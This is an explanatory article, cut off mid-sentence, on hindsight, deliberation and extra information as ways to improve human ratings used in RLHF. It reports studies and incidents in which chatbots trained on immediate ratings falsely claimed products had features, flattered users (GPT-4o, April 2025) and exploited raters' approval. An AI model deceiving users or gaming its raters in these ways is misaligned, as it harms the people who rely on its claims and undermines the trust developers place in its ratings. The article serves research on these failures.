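# Hindsight, deliberation and extra information as ways to get considered ratings from human raters

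## What is the difference between a quick rating and a considered one, and why does it matter in training?

Companies train AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on people's opinions of the models' output. A person scores a reply or picks the better of two, and training then makes the model more likely to write replies like the ones people preferred. A *rater* is anyone whose scores or choices help train or test a model, whether a paid contractor or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button.

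Raters usually judge a model's reply straight away. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* that developers often collect this feedback before anyone has acted on the reply or checked its claims. Such a *snap rating* rests on what the rater sees and believes at that moment. A *reflective judgment* is the one the same rater would reach with enough time, the relevant information and careful thought. The two often agree. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that many ratings measure a real preference, but even they grant that raters probably have stable views when one reply is clearly better than the other. Snap ratings are a problem when a reply looks good at first and worse later, because a model trained on them learns to write replies that look good at first.

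### From ratings to a training target

The standard method for training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing a rater two outputs, A and B, for the same prompt and recording which one she chooses. They use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any output a numerical score r. Third, they train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step because people are too slow to judge every output produced in training.

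The usual formula for fitting the scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A and B have equal scores, it predicts that raters will choose A half the time; if A scores one point higher, it predicts they will choose A about 73% of the time. Fitting means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

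RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also uses worked examples and problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert describes RLHF as mostly shaping style and subtle preferences that are hard to put into numbers, and its reward as "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one really wants to know.

A small error in a proxy can have large effects once a model trains against it. Developers normally restrain the last step with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to this problem in the ideal case of a perfectly flexible model:

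π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · e^(β·r(y))

Here π_base(y) is the probability that the original model gives reply y, π(y) is the probability after training, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Raters who glance at the two replies prefer the agreeing one in 55% of comparisons, so the fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. On reflection, the same raters would prefer the agreeing one in only 45% of comparisons, which gives a gap of about −0.2. Training multiplies the original odds of agreement, 1 to 4, by e raised to β times the gap. The table gives the resulting share of agreeing replies.

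| Training strength β | Trained on snap ratings (55% prefer agreement) | Trained on reflective judgments (45% prefer agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | under 1% |

The raters in the middle column split almost evenly, but training favors the higher-scoring response rather than reproducing their split. Agreement scores higher, so the model can end up agreeing with mistakes 93% of the time, which none of these raters asked for.

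If careless raters err at random, in both directions, their errors tend to cancel as comparisons accumulate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that when many judgments shift the same way, the shift survives averaging, even if every rater works independently. More data then only makes the biased result more precise. They hypothesize that stressful working conditions might shift raters' choices and have not yet tested this, but the statistical argument applies to any shared bias, including a preference for pleasant answers.

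Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an unfounded objection, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model draw several replies to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest, which is a simple way of optimising for the reward. Drawing more replies increased agreement with the user's error on the prompts where agreeing replies scored higher, and reduced it on the rest. The fault therefore lay in the reward scores rather than in the optimisation. Because the experiment tested finished reward models, it does not show how much of the preference for agreement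 came from the raters and how much from fitting the models to their ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which it said 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

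OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more technical detail on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can also favour agreeable replies. Other changes included ways of using memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

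This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company published no experiment that separated the effect of the clicks from the rest. The case still illustrates well how two kinds of judgment can disagree. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model, and the results suggested that they liked it. Results on the standard test sets were also good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called that the wrong decision.

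In its first account, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and that it would refine its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the second, it promised to change how it decides whether to release a model. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and treat faults of behaviour as grounds for holding back a release even when the user numbers look good. In August, OpenAI reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed its use of feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". None of the three posts gives details of those measures, so outsiders cannot tell how much closer they come to considered judgment.

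### Four ways a snap rating goes wrong

People can rate a response before they know how it turned out. Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked eight people to rate their conversations with chatbots immediately, and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Among the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust changed in 40 and fell in 32 of those. The sample is tiny and most of the conversations were about homework, but the interviews help explain the pattern. One participant had thought a chatbot's recipe useful until she cooked it, found parts of it confusing and ended up with less food than she expected. The natural remedy is to ask for ratings in hindsight, after the rater has seen what happened or a simulation of it. In *RLHS* (2025), models trained with ordinary RLHF scored higher on immediate satisfaction, while those trained on hindsight ratings scored higher on later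 ratings and on actual benefit to the user.

In other cases, the rater lacks a deciding fact that already exists. An estate agent in the same small study repeated a chatbot's description of a workplace policy to her colleagues, certain that it was right, until one of them told her that the policy had been repealed. Someone could have told her this when she first read the reply. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the harder example of deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which takes detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. The rater in such cases needs more information, and the difficulty is deciding who should choose it for her.

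Other raters have all the relevant information but too little time to work through it. A long program may contain one wrong line, and a proposal for a city's transport system may take days to assess. Irving and Askell note that quick answers mostly reflect fast, intuitive thinking. The obvious remedy is to give raters more time. Ghafouri and colleagues provide some evidence that intuitive answers can lean in one direction, and so behave like the 55% in the example above. In two collections of ratings, they found that raters' inconsistencies were systematically skewed. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, though some of that shift may come from losing people with different values rather than from removing error.

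Finally, a rater may know the facts and have thought about them for an hour without hearing the case against her view. Irving and Askell imagine someone choosing between holidays in Alaska and Bali. She prefers Bali until one adviser objects that her passport won't arrive in time, and prefers it again when the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A rating taken right after the objection would have been wrong. Discussion is meant to help. Raters can talk with each other or, as Irving and Askell propose, judge a debate between two AI systems. Irving and Askell warn that debate may amplify a poor judge's weaknesses as readily as a good judge's strengths.

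These causes overlap in practice, since hindsight often brings information and discussion takes time. Identifying the cause still matters because fixing one doesn't always fix another. For example, ten more minutes with the chatbot's answer would not have told the estate agent about the repeal unless she had spent them looking it up.

### Tasks with a checkable answer and tasks without one

How to recognise a bad rating depends on the task. In a *checkable* task, such as solving an equation or writing a program that passes a set of tests, one can compare the result with a fact or test that does not depend on anybody's approval. Researchers usually call such tasks verifiable, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) contrasts them with tasks judged on aesthetics or creativity, where the reward has to come from people or from models of their preferences. Checkable tasks can still be hard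 to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes problems that a simple rule can grade from those that require intermediate reasoning to tell whether an answer matches the correct one. A rater without the right knowledge may also be unable to check a claim that an expert could settle in a minute.

*Exploitation* is easy to define on checkable tasks. The model gets higher ratings through a weakness in the rating process, but its answers don't improve. Anyone with access to both the ratings and the test results can see that only the ratings have gone up.

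In an *evaluative* task, such as writing a moving poem, success means at least partly that people judge the result good. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes questions by the standard a rater applies. Whether a medication dose is correct does not depend on what anyone believes, but whether an expression is offensive depends on what some community believes or values. Coyne adds questions on which reasonable people keep disagreeing and neither kind of standard settles the answer. A single reply can raise several of these questions, since medical advice has to be accurate and should also be kind.

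In evaluative tasks, such as writing a poem to move readers, the rater's approval is the only standard, so it is hard to see how a model could cheat. Reflective judgment offers an answer. Suppose a reader gives a poem top marks, then reads nine more by the same model and finds the same closing image in every one. If she now takes back her praise for the first poem, the model had exploited her approval. It had not if she knows about the repetition, thinks it over and still admires the poem, however calculated the effect was. The test is whether the rater would withdraw her approval on reflection, which doesn't depend on any external fact about what makes a poem good.

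Irving and Askell define the target for AI training in much the same way, as the answer people would give once someone had pointed out their biases and they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. They concede that it is unclear whether this is well defined for real people, and philosophers have long argued over such idealised preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a more modest notion, "reflective endorsement", which is how much a person still supports the way things went when she looks back from a particular later time. It is easier to ask people about this, but the answer depends on the time chosen, since someone may endorse a conversation the next day and regret it a year later. A model trained on better ratings may also still learn to win approval that passes the checks in use but that raters would withdraw after further thought.

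The test can be hard to apply, as the aftermath of the GPT-4o rollback shows. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it lacked the manner of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had long since returned to its more balanced version. According to the timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October that a new version could have a personality closer to what people had liked about 4o. Many of these users had grown attached to the model and built up private ways of talking with it, so they were not reacting to a first impression. Their approval had lasted, but people can stay attached to something they would not approve of on reflection. To call their approval exploited, one would have to name something these users had not known or considered, and show that it changed their minds.

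## Does rating after the outcome is known make models more honest?

Experiments so far suggest that rating after the outcome is known makes models more honest when the outcome is a plain fact, such as whether a television has the resolution a customer asked for. The main evidence comes from Kaiqu Liang and four colleagues at Princeton University. They trained some shopping chatbots on snap ratings and others on hindsight ratings, which a simulated customer gave after finding out what she had bought. The chatbots trained on snap ratings often told customers that a product had a feature it lacked, while those trained on hindsight ratings rarely did. However, at least one of the hindsight-trained chatbots left out something the customer would have wanted to know.

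The researchers call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They first posted *RLHS* in January 2025 with only the shopping task. By June they had added two more tasks, a test with a weaker simulator and several standard benchmarks. They published it in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, with the same main claims.

Waiting for real outcomes would take a long time, and letting people act on bad advice would be unethical, so the method simulates the outcomes. A user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as buying a television. A simulator then generates a report of how the decision turned out. The user rates the chatbot only after reading this report, and training then follows ordinary RLHF. A language model played the user in the training runs, though a person could do so.

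### Why an inaccurate simulation can still help

When a user finishes talking to a chatbot, she has certain beliefs and will act on them. Let z be her state of mind at that point, and let s be the facts that matter to her decision. EU(s, z) is the benefit she can expect if the facts are s and she acts as a person in state z would. In slightly simplified notation, *RLHS* defines the *foresight value* of the conversation as

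V_foresight(z) = Σ_s b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

where b(s | z) is the probability that she herself gives to s after the conversation. This is how well she expects things to go, and a snap rating depends on it. The *hindsight value* is

V_hindsight(z) = Σ_s p(s) · EU(s, z)

where p(s) is the simulator's probability for s. Only the probabilities differ. In the first formula, the chatbot's reply affects both what the user does and how well she expects it to turn out. In the second, the reply affects only what she does, provided that the simulator never sees the conversation. A chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value just by making her optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading her to a better choice. When the simulator is a language model, keeping it in the dark is easy, because the developer can leave the conversation out of its prompt.

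Here is an example with invented numbers. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot doesn't know whether the only one in stock has it. In fact, 10% of such televisions do. A suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without one 0. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, she leaves. If it claims that the television has 8K, she is 95% sure that the claim is true and buys the television.

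| How the customer's rating arises | Chatbot admits it doesn't know | Chatbot claims 8K |
|---|---|---|
| Snap rating, from her own 95% confidence | 0 | +0.90 |
| Hindsight, simulator puts the chance at 10% | 0 | −0.80 |
| Hindsight, simulator puts the chance at 30% | 0 | −0.40 |
| Hindsight, simulator puts the chance at 60% | 0 | +0.20 |

A simulator that puts the chance at 30% is wrong by a factor of three but still favours the honest reply, while one that puts it at 60% favours the false claim. Simulation errors can do harm, but the chatbot cannot make them worse by talking up the product. *RLHS* concludes from this that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes. The chatbot could still learn to exploit existing errors, for example by recommending whatever type of television the simulator overrates.

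A simulator may pick up such errors in its own training. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model learned to predict the results of a simulated robot's pushes. The researchers could calculate the true probabilities by listing every combination of hidden friction, delay and position error. At first, the model's estimates of the danger were off by only 2.4 percentage points in layouts it had not seen. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that could not happen, and the robot then held back from safe pushes. Predicting the results of a robot's pushes is very different from predicting a shopper's satisfaction, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a developer who uses a chat model as a simulator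 would do well to test it against known outcomes, and to use a fixed copy rather than the model that is still in training.

### How far ahead the rater has to see

Some advice takes years to pay off, and no simulation can run forever. A theorem in *RLHS* limits the error that comes from stopping after N steps. It gives later benefits less weight: each step counts γ times as much as the step before, with γ between 0 and 1. If r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible benefit in one step, then stopping early can misstate the difference between two courses of events by at most

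γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Suppose γ = 0.9, the best and worst steps differ in value by 1, and one conversation leads to results worth 1 more in total than another. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who saw everything would prefer the better conversation 73% of the time. The table shows the range this percentage can fall in if she sees only N steps.

| Steps seen after the conversation (N) | Largest possible error | Chance that she prefers the better conversation |
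|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | anywhere from under 0.1% to over 99.9% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 48% to 89% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 72% to 74% |

The first row corresponds to ordinary RLHF. Two endless futures can differ by at most 10 in this example, so an error of up to 9 could reverse almost any comparison between them. By 50 steps, the rater chooses nearly as she would with complete hindsight. This speed depends heavily on γ. If γ is 0.99, as it might be for advice about a career or a long illness, the possible error at 50 steps is still about 60, and reducing it to 0.05 takes around 750 steps.

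The result holds only if the rater sees what happens during those steps and scores it correctly. The January 2025 version of *RLHS* explicitly assumes that the human "can accurately estimate all rewards received so far". A rater who never notices a harm won't lower the rating for it, however long the simulation runs. The formula also covers only the error from stopping early, not the error from an inaccurate simulator. The case for using imperfect simulators depends on a separate argument that the chatbot can't influence them.

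The researchers did not test the formula directly. Each simulation had one decision and one outcome, and they varied how much the rater learned about that outcome.

### Chatbots for shopping, restaurants and courses

In the shopping task, a customer chooses between three products of the same type, such as televisions or dishwashers, or buys nothing. Each product has a price, and a list marks each of eight features as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot can read the list, but the customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about everything else. She has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wants to pay as little as possible. The restaurant and course tasks work the same way, with cuisines and subjects in place of product types.

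The researchers score the customer's actual benefit, which they call true utility, by a simple rule. Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing an option that fails the requirement scores −1. Choosing a suitable option scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. (In the January 2025 version, any suitable purchase scored 1 if the customer had not asked for a low price.)

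In one test, chatbots advised a customer choosing among three televisions. Option A cost $1,860 and option C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. Option B cost $1,010 and had no resolution listed. Buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 0.77. The chatbot trained on snap ratings recommended B as the cheapest television with 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that A and C had 8K and that C was cheaper, and she bought C.

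A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied all the ratings for training. It played a customer who had talked to the chatbots of two shops, and it chose the shop whose service she found more satisfactory. Each task used 10,000 of these choices for training. With snap ratings, the simulated customer chose immediately after the conversations. With *partial hindsight*, she first learned some of the facts, such as whether her purchase met her requirement, and with *oracle hindsight*, she first learned all of them.

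The next table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. The researchers trained it with two common algorithms. PPO trains the chatbot against a reward model, as in standard RLHF, while DPO trains it directly on the pairs of conversations. Ratings and utility both run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | PPO: rating | PPO: utility | DPO: rating | DPO: utility |
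|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

When trained with PPO on snap ratings, the chatbot earned almost perfect ratings but left its simulated customers far worse off than if they had bought nothing. Their average utility was −0.71, and since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of them bought something that failed their one requirement. Ratings rose steadily during this training while utility fell, whereas with hindsight ratings both rose.

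Hindsight turned a harmful chatbot into a mildly useful one. Its utility of 0.18 is only a little better than buying nothing, although a perfect score was impossible because some customers had no suitable product to buy. Oracle hindsight did not help much more than partial hindsight. The researchers take this as a sign that the problem is people's mistaken predictions more than how much they can see. A simpler explanation is that partial hindsight already reveals the fact that matters most in this task.

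PPO training still raised utility to 0.12 with a weaker simulator, when Llama-2-7B itself simulated the outcomes instead of a model ten times its size. This fits the argument that a simulator can be useful without being accurate. It is harder to judge how inaccurate the simulations were, because two versions of the paper describe them differently. The January 2025 version describes the system as giving the customer "ground truth information" about her purchase, while the June version describes a language model simulating the result. Both versions report the same 0.18 for partial hindsight, so the main experiment may have involved very little simulation error.

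In the restaurant and course tasks, which used the newer Llama-3-8B, training on snap ratings again raised immediate satisfaction and lowered utility, while training on hindsight ratings again raised utility.

The models trained on shopping alone were also tested on unrelated tasks. One benchmark, HaluEval, tests whether a model can tell if a text contains made-up claims. On its question-answering part, the original Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% after training on snap ratings and 58% after training on hindsight ratings. On the hallucination tasks in another benchmark, TrustLLM, average accuracy was 44% for the original model, 43% after snap ratings and 50% after hindsight ratings. Sycophancy, measured by how far the model's answers shift with a user's stated preferences, changed little, from 68.5% to 70.0% with snap ratings and to 66.7% with hindsight ratings. Some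 of the truthfulness carried over to other tasks, but most of the differences are small and reported without margins of error.

Partial hindsight can leave a customer unaware that she overpaid. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight told her that only A met her requirement, and she bought it. Under the scoring rule she still gets 770/950, or 0.81. She learns that her dishwasher has adjustable racks, but not that she could have saved $180 by buying B. The researchers point out that partial hindsight might therefore encourage a chatbot to mislead customers about prices.

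### The study with 200 people

A language model had supplied the training feedback, so the researchers checked whether real customers would react the same way. They recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Each person got one shopping scenario with a preset requirement and talked to a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on either snap ratings or partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature, ask about the price or make a decision, but they could not type freely, and the chatbot's answers were prepared in advance. After deciding, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, everybody rated the service again, and buyers could keep the product or return it.

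| | Chatbot trained on snap ratings | Chatbot trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots looked equally good on immediate ratings, but their later ratings, utility and regret differed by far more than chance would explain. The January 2025 version of *RLHS* also reports that the chatbots' rate of stating falsehoods in the ten scenarios fell from 80% with immediate ratings to 0% with hindsight.

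Hindsight training also made people's first impressions more informative. Participants who had talked to the chatbot trained on hindsight gave higher immediate ratings when they were better off. With the other chatbot, immediate ratings had no significant relation to utility. A plausible explanation is that a truthful chatbot gives people accurate expectations, and their first reactions are based on those expectations. If the effect holds up elsewhere, training on hindsight ratings would also make the easily collected thumbs-up ratings that follow more trustworthy.

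The study is convincing about these chatbots in this shop, but its design limits what one can infer from it. The 200 participants reacted to only about twenty sets of prepared answers, from two chatbots in ten scenarios. The researchers gave participants an explicit requirement, whereas real customers often discover what they need only after using a product for a while. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they could not find out whether a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

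The experiment also does not separate the effect of waiting from the effect of being informed. Whether a television has 8K resolution is settled before the conversation starts, so a rater could have checked the product list and judged the chatbot immediately. A comparison group that rated immediately with the list would show whether the benefit came from seeing the outcome or just from learning the fact. Without that comparison, the results support giving raters the missing fact at some point before they rate. They are weaker evidence about cases like the disappointing recipe, where nobody could have known the result in advance.

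The language model was a good stand-in for people on this task. In a separate check with ten scenarios and 30 people per scenario, it preferred the same shop as the majority every time and made the same purchase decision 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and a majority vote doesn't show how much individuals disagree.

### Did the chatbots know that their claims were false?

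Snap ratings could lead a model to make false claims by making it either mistaken about the facts or indifferent to them. To find out which, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the shopping chatbots further in *Machine Bullshit*, whose title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for whether it is true. They made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the chatbot's list showed that the cheapest of the three products had the required feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or gave no information about it. They then counted how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the product had the feature.

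| What the chatbot's list said about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training for immediate satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the chatbot told most customers that the cheap product had what they wanted, regardless of what was on its list. False claims were most common when the list didn't cover what the customer wanted, which is also when a customer would find them hardest to check.

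The researchers then asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same features and used the probabilities of its answers to estimate its beliefs. These beliefs had changed much less than its claims. The researchers interpret this to mean that the trained model still had a fairly accurate picture of the facts but was much less likely to report them truthfully. It is fair to call this dishonesty, as long as "belief" is understood to mean the probability of a model's answer to a test question.

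Four of the six researchers had also worked on *RLHS*, and the study used the same trained models, so it is not an independent replication. It examined only chatbots trained for immediate satisfaction, so it is still unknown whether hindsight training brings a model's claims back into line with its beliefs. The dishwasher case gives some reason for doubt, because hindsight ratings penalise a falsehood only if it leads to an outcome that disappoints the rater. A chatbot could learn to be truthful only about what the customer will find out. The improved benchmark scores suggest that hindsight training also makes chatbots somewhat more truthful in general, but a direct test would repeat the *Machine Bullshit* measurements on chatbots trained with hindsight and include features that the customer never checks.

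### Other ways of learning from what happens next

Other researchers had already tried simulating what happens next before a reply is judged. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) addresses the problem that raters tend to see a clarifying question before they can see its results. Its method simulates the user's answer and has the model reply again. A rater then chooses between the question and a direct answer, based on which one led to the reply the user was looking for. If both did equally well, the rater prefers the direct answer, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needless questions.

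*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) looks further ahead by continuing the conversation for several turns with a simulated user who has a hidden goal, then scoring the whole conversation. The score measures success at the task, for example by comparing a solution to a maths problem with the correct one. It also subtracts points for length and adds points for engagement, as judged by a language model. A reply's reward is the average score of the conversations that follow from it.

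The method worked better than simply telling a model to ask questions. Its best-performing variants raised accuracy on hard maths problems from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests from 11% to 14%. On a document-editing task, forward-looking rewards also worked better than rewards for the immediate reply. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time taken by 10.4%, compared with assistants trained in the usual way.

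The simulated user in *CollabLLM* has to read the assistant's replies to answer them, and the simulated customer in *RLHS* reads them too. The rating in *RLHS* is protected from the assistant's persuasion because the facts about the product come from elsewhere. The correct solution to a maths problem gives *CollabLLM* similar protection. But the judge scores engagement from the conversation alone, so an assistant might raise that score by being lively rather than helpful. Wu and colleagues measured satisfaction and time saved, but did not test whether their assistant became more honest.

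Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without simulation and learn from what real users write next. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant says yes and adds a few words, and the user complains. The researchers show the model the complaint along with the original question and calculate how likely it now finds each word of its earlier reply. The signal for each word is

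A = ln [ P(word, with the user's next message in view) / P(word, without it) ]

If the complaint cuts the probability of an extra word from 80% to 20%, then A is ln(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely. The word "yes" keeps roughly the same probability, so its signal is close to zero. The model's own probabilities thus identify which part of the reply the user objected to, without anyone having to give a rating.

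The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 conversations that people had held with older versions of ChatGPT. Most scores improved a little. For Qwen3-8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better of two replies, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the share of prompts on which it followed precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

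Kleine Buening and colleagues call the model's revised probabilities its "hindsight" policy, but the revision uses only the user's next message. That message contains a real outcome if, for example, the user has run the assistant's code and reports an error. But a user who has just been wrongly told that a television has 8K resolution may reply "Great, thanks!", which gives the method no reason to correct the claim. She would have to come back after delivery and complain in the same conversation. The feedback is easy to collect because users write these messages anyway, and the method suits faults they notice at once, such as an ignored instruction, but it does little about the false hopes that hindsight simulation targets.

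### When the outcome is itself a judgment

All three tasks in *RLHS* depend on listed facts. In the restaurant task, a diner may care about ambience, service or the quality of the desserts, which are matters of judgment in real life. *RLHS* treats each as a feature that a restaurant either has or lacks, so the diner's satisfaction depends on a checkable fact.

Advice about products suits the method because a product's features stay the same whatever the chatbot says about them, so the simulator can ignore the reply. If a user asks for a program, the outcome depends on what the assistant wrote, so the simulator has to use it. *RLHS* gives the example of code that fits a curve to some data. One solution matches the data perfectly but fails on new data, while another looks slightly worse but generalizes better. Running both on new data would let a rater with no expertise see which is better.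 Flattery wouldn't affect the test results, although a program can sometimes cheat a badly designed test.

If a user instead asks for a moving poem, a language model simulating the outcome would have to read the poem and predict whether she will still admire it next week. If an overwrought last line would win her over for the wrong reasons, it may well also inflate the prediction of a simulator trained on people's writing and ratings. The separation that made the shopping experiment work would then be gone. Hindsight may still help, but the later judgment would have to come from a real reader.

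Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension that could collect such judgments, and used it in their small study of how people's trust in chatbots changes. It picks out conversations on topics such as travel, shopping or homework, and counts a later email as related if it is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. Users can also share which websites they visited in between, which helps explain why they changed their minds. After discussing a school project with a chatbot, one participant looked up several research papers and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy.

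Real hindsight of this kind is slow to gather. In two weeks, the tool recorded 182 conversations, and fewer than half received a second rating. Ratings of accuracy fell in 20 of the 23 cases where they changed, and ratings of clarity fell in all 29. Only the drop in trust was statistically significant, at p = 0.045. With five qualities tested, the chance of at least one such result by luck is around one in four or five. The tool records both ratings, so whoever uses the data has to decide which one is correct.

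## What does a rating given afterwards still miss?

In the shopping study, the researchers told buyers whether their product met the requirement. Real users often get no such report and may never discover that the advice was bad. The result may also depend more on luck than on the advice, or take longer to appear than the developer is willing to wait.

### Harm the user never discovers

Some users return to a chatbot conversation after acting on it and give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which provides a hindsight rating without researchers having to ask for one. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of the ratings were thumbs-up. They used a language model to search the transcripts for signs that the conversation had led the user to adopt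 a false belief, make a value judgment that was not really her own, or act against her values.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief, but much less often to those with an action or value judgment they regretted. Examples from a separate sample of Claude conversations illustrate the difference. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and soon wished they had trusted their own intuition. Others had become convinced of conspiracies or secret surveillance. Some of them ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet most still held the belief. Bad consequences don't correct a belief if the believer can explain them away. Someone who thinks her colleagues are plotting against her can take a quarrel at work as further proof.

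The contrast in ratings partly reflects how the researchers found these cases. They identified regretted actions largely by users' expressions of regret, and such users rarely click thumbs-up. They identified false beliefs partly by users' remarks that Claude had opened their eyes, and people who write that are probably pleased. The safer conclusion is that users don't rate a chatbot lower for a false belief they still hold. Conversations that only had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions also got above-average ratings, and that finding doesn't depend on what users said about the effects.

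The ratings also come only from users who chose to give them, whose conversations may have been unusually good or bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and users saw no other reply for comparison. A user may have liked a conversation for its warmth and detail, despite the false belief.

Developers also don't train on raw clicks alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a harmful reply, such as one confirming a delusion, and sampled up to 32 replies to each. Picking the highest-scoring reply did not change the share of harmful replies much. The reward model did not strongly favour harmful replies, as users' clicks might suggest it would, but it did not reliably score them lower either.

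Waiting longer should help with actions the user regrets, since she is the best judge of whether she regrets something. It helps less with false beliefs, because even when they can be checked, as many can, the user sees no reason to check them. Somebody else has to look at the evidence.

### Good advice with bad luck

Even a rater who sees the whole outcome may draw the wrong lesson from it. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. The classic demonstration is *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), in which 20 students read short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides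 to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

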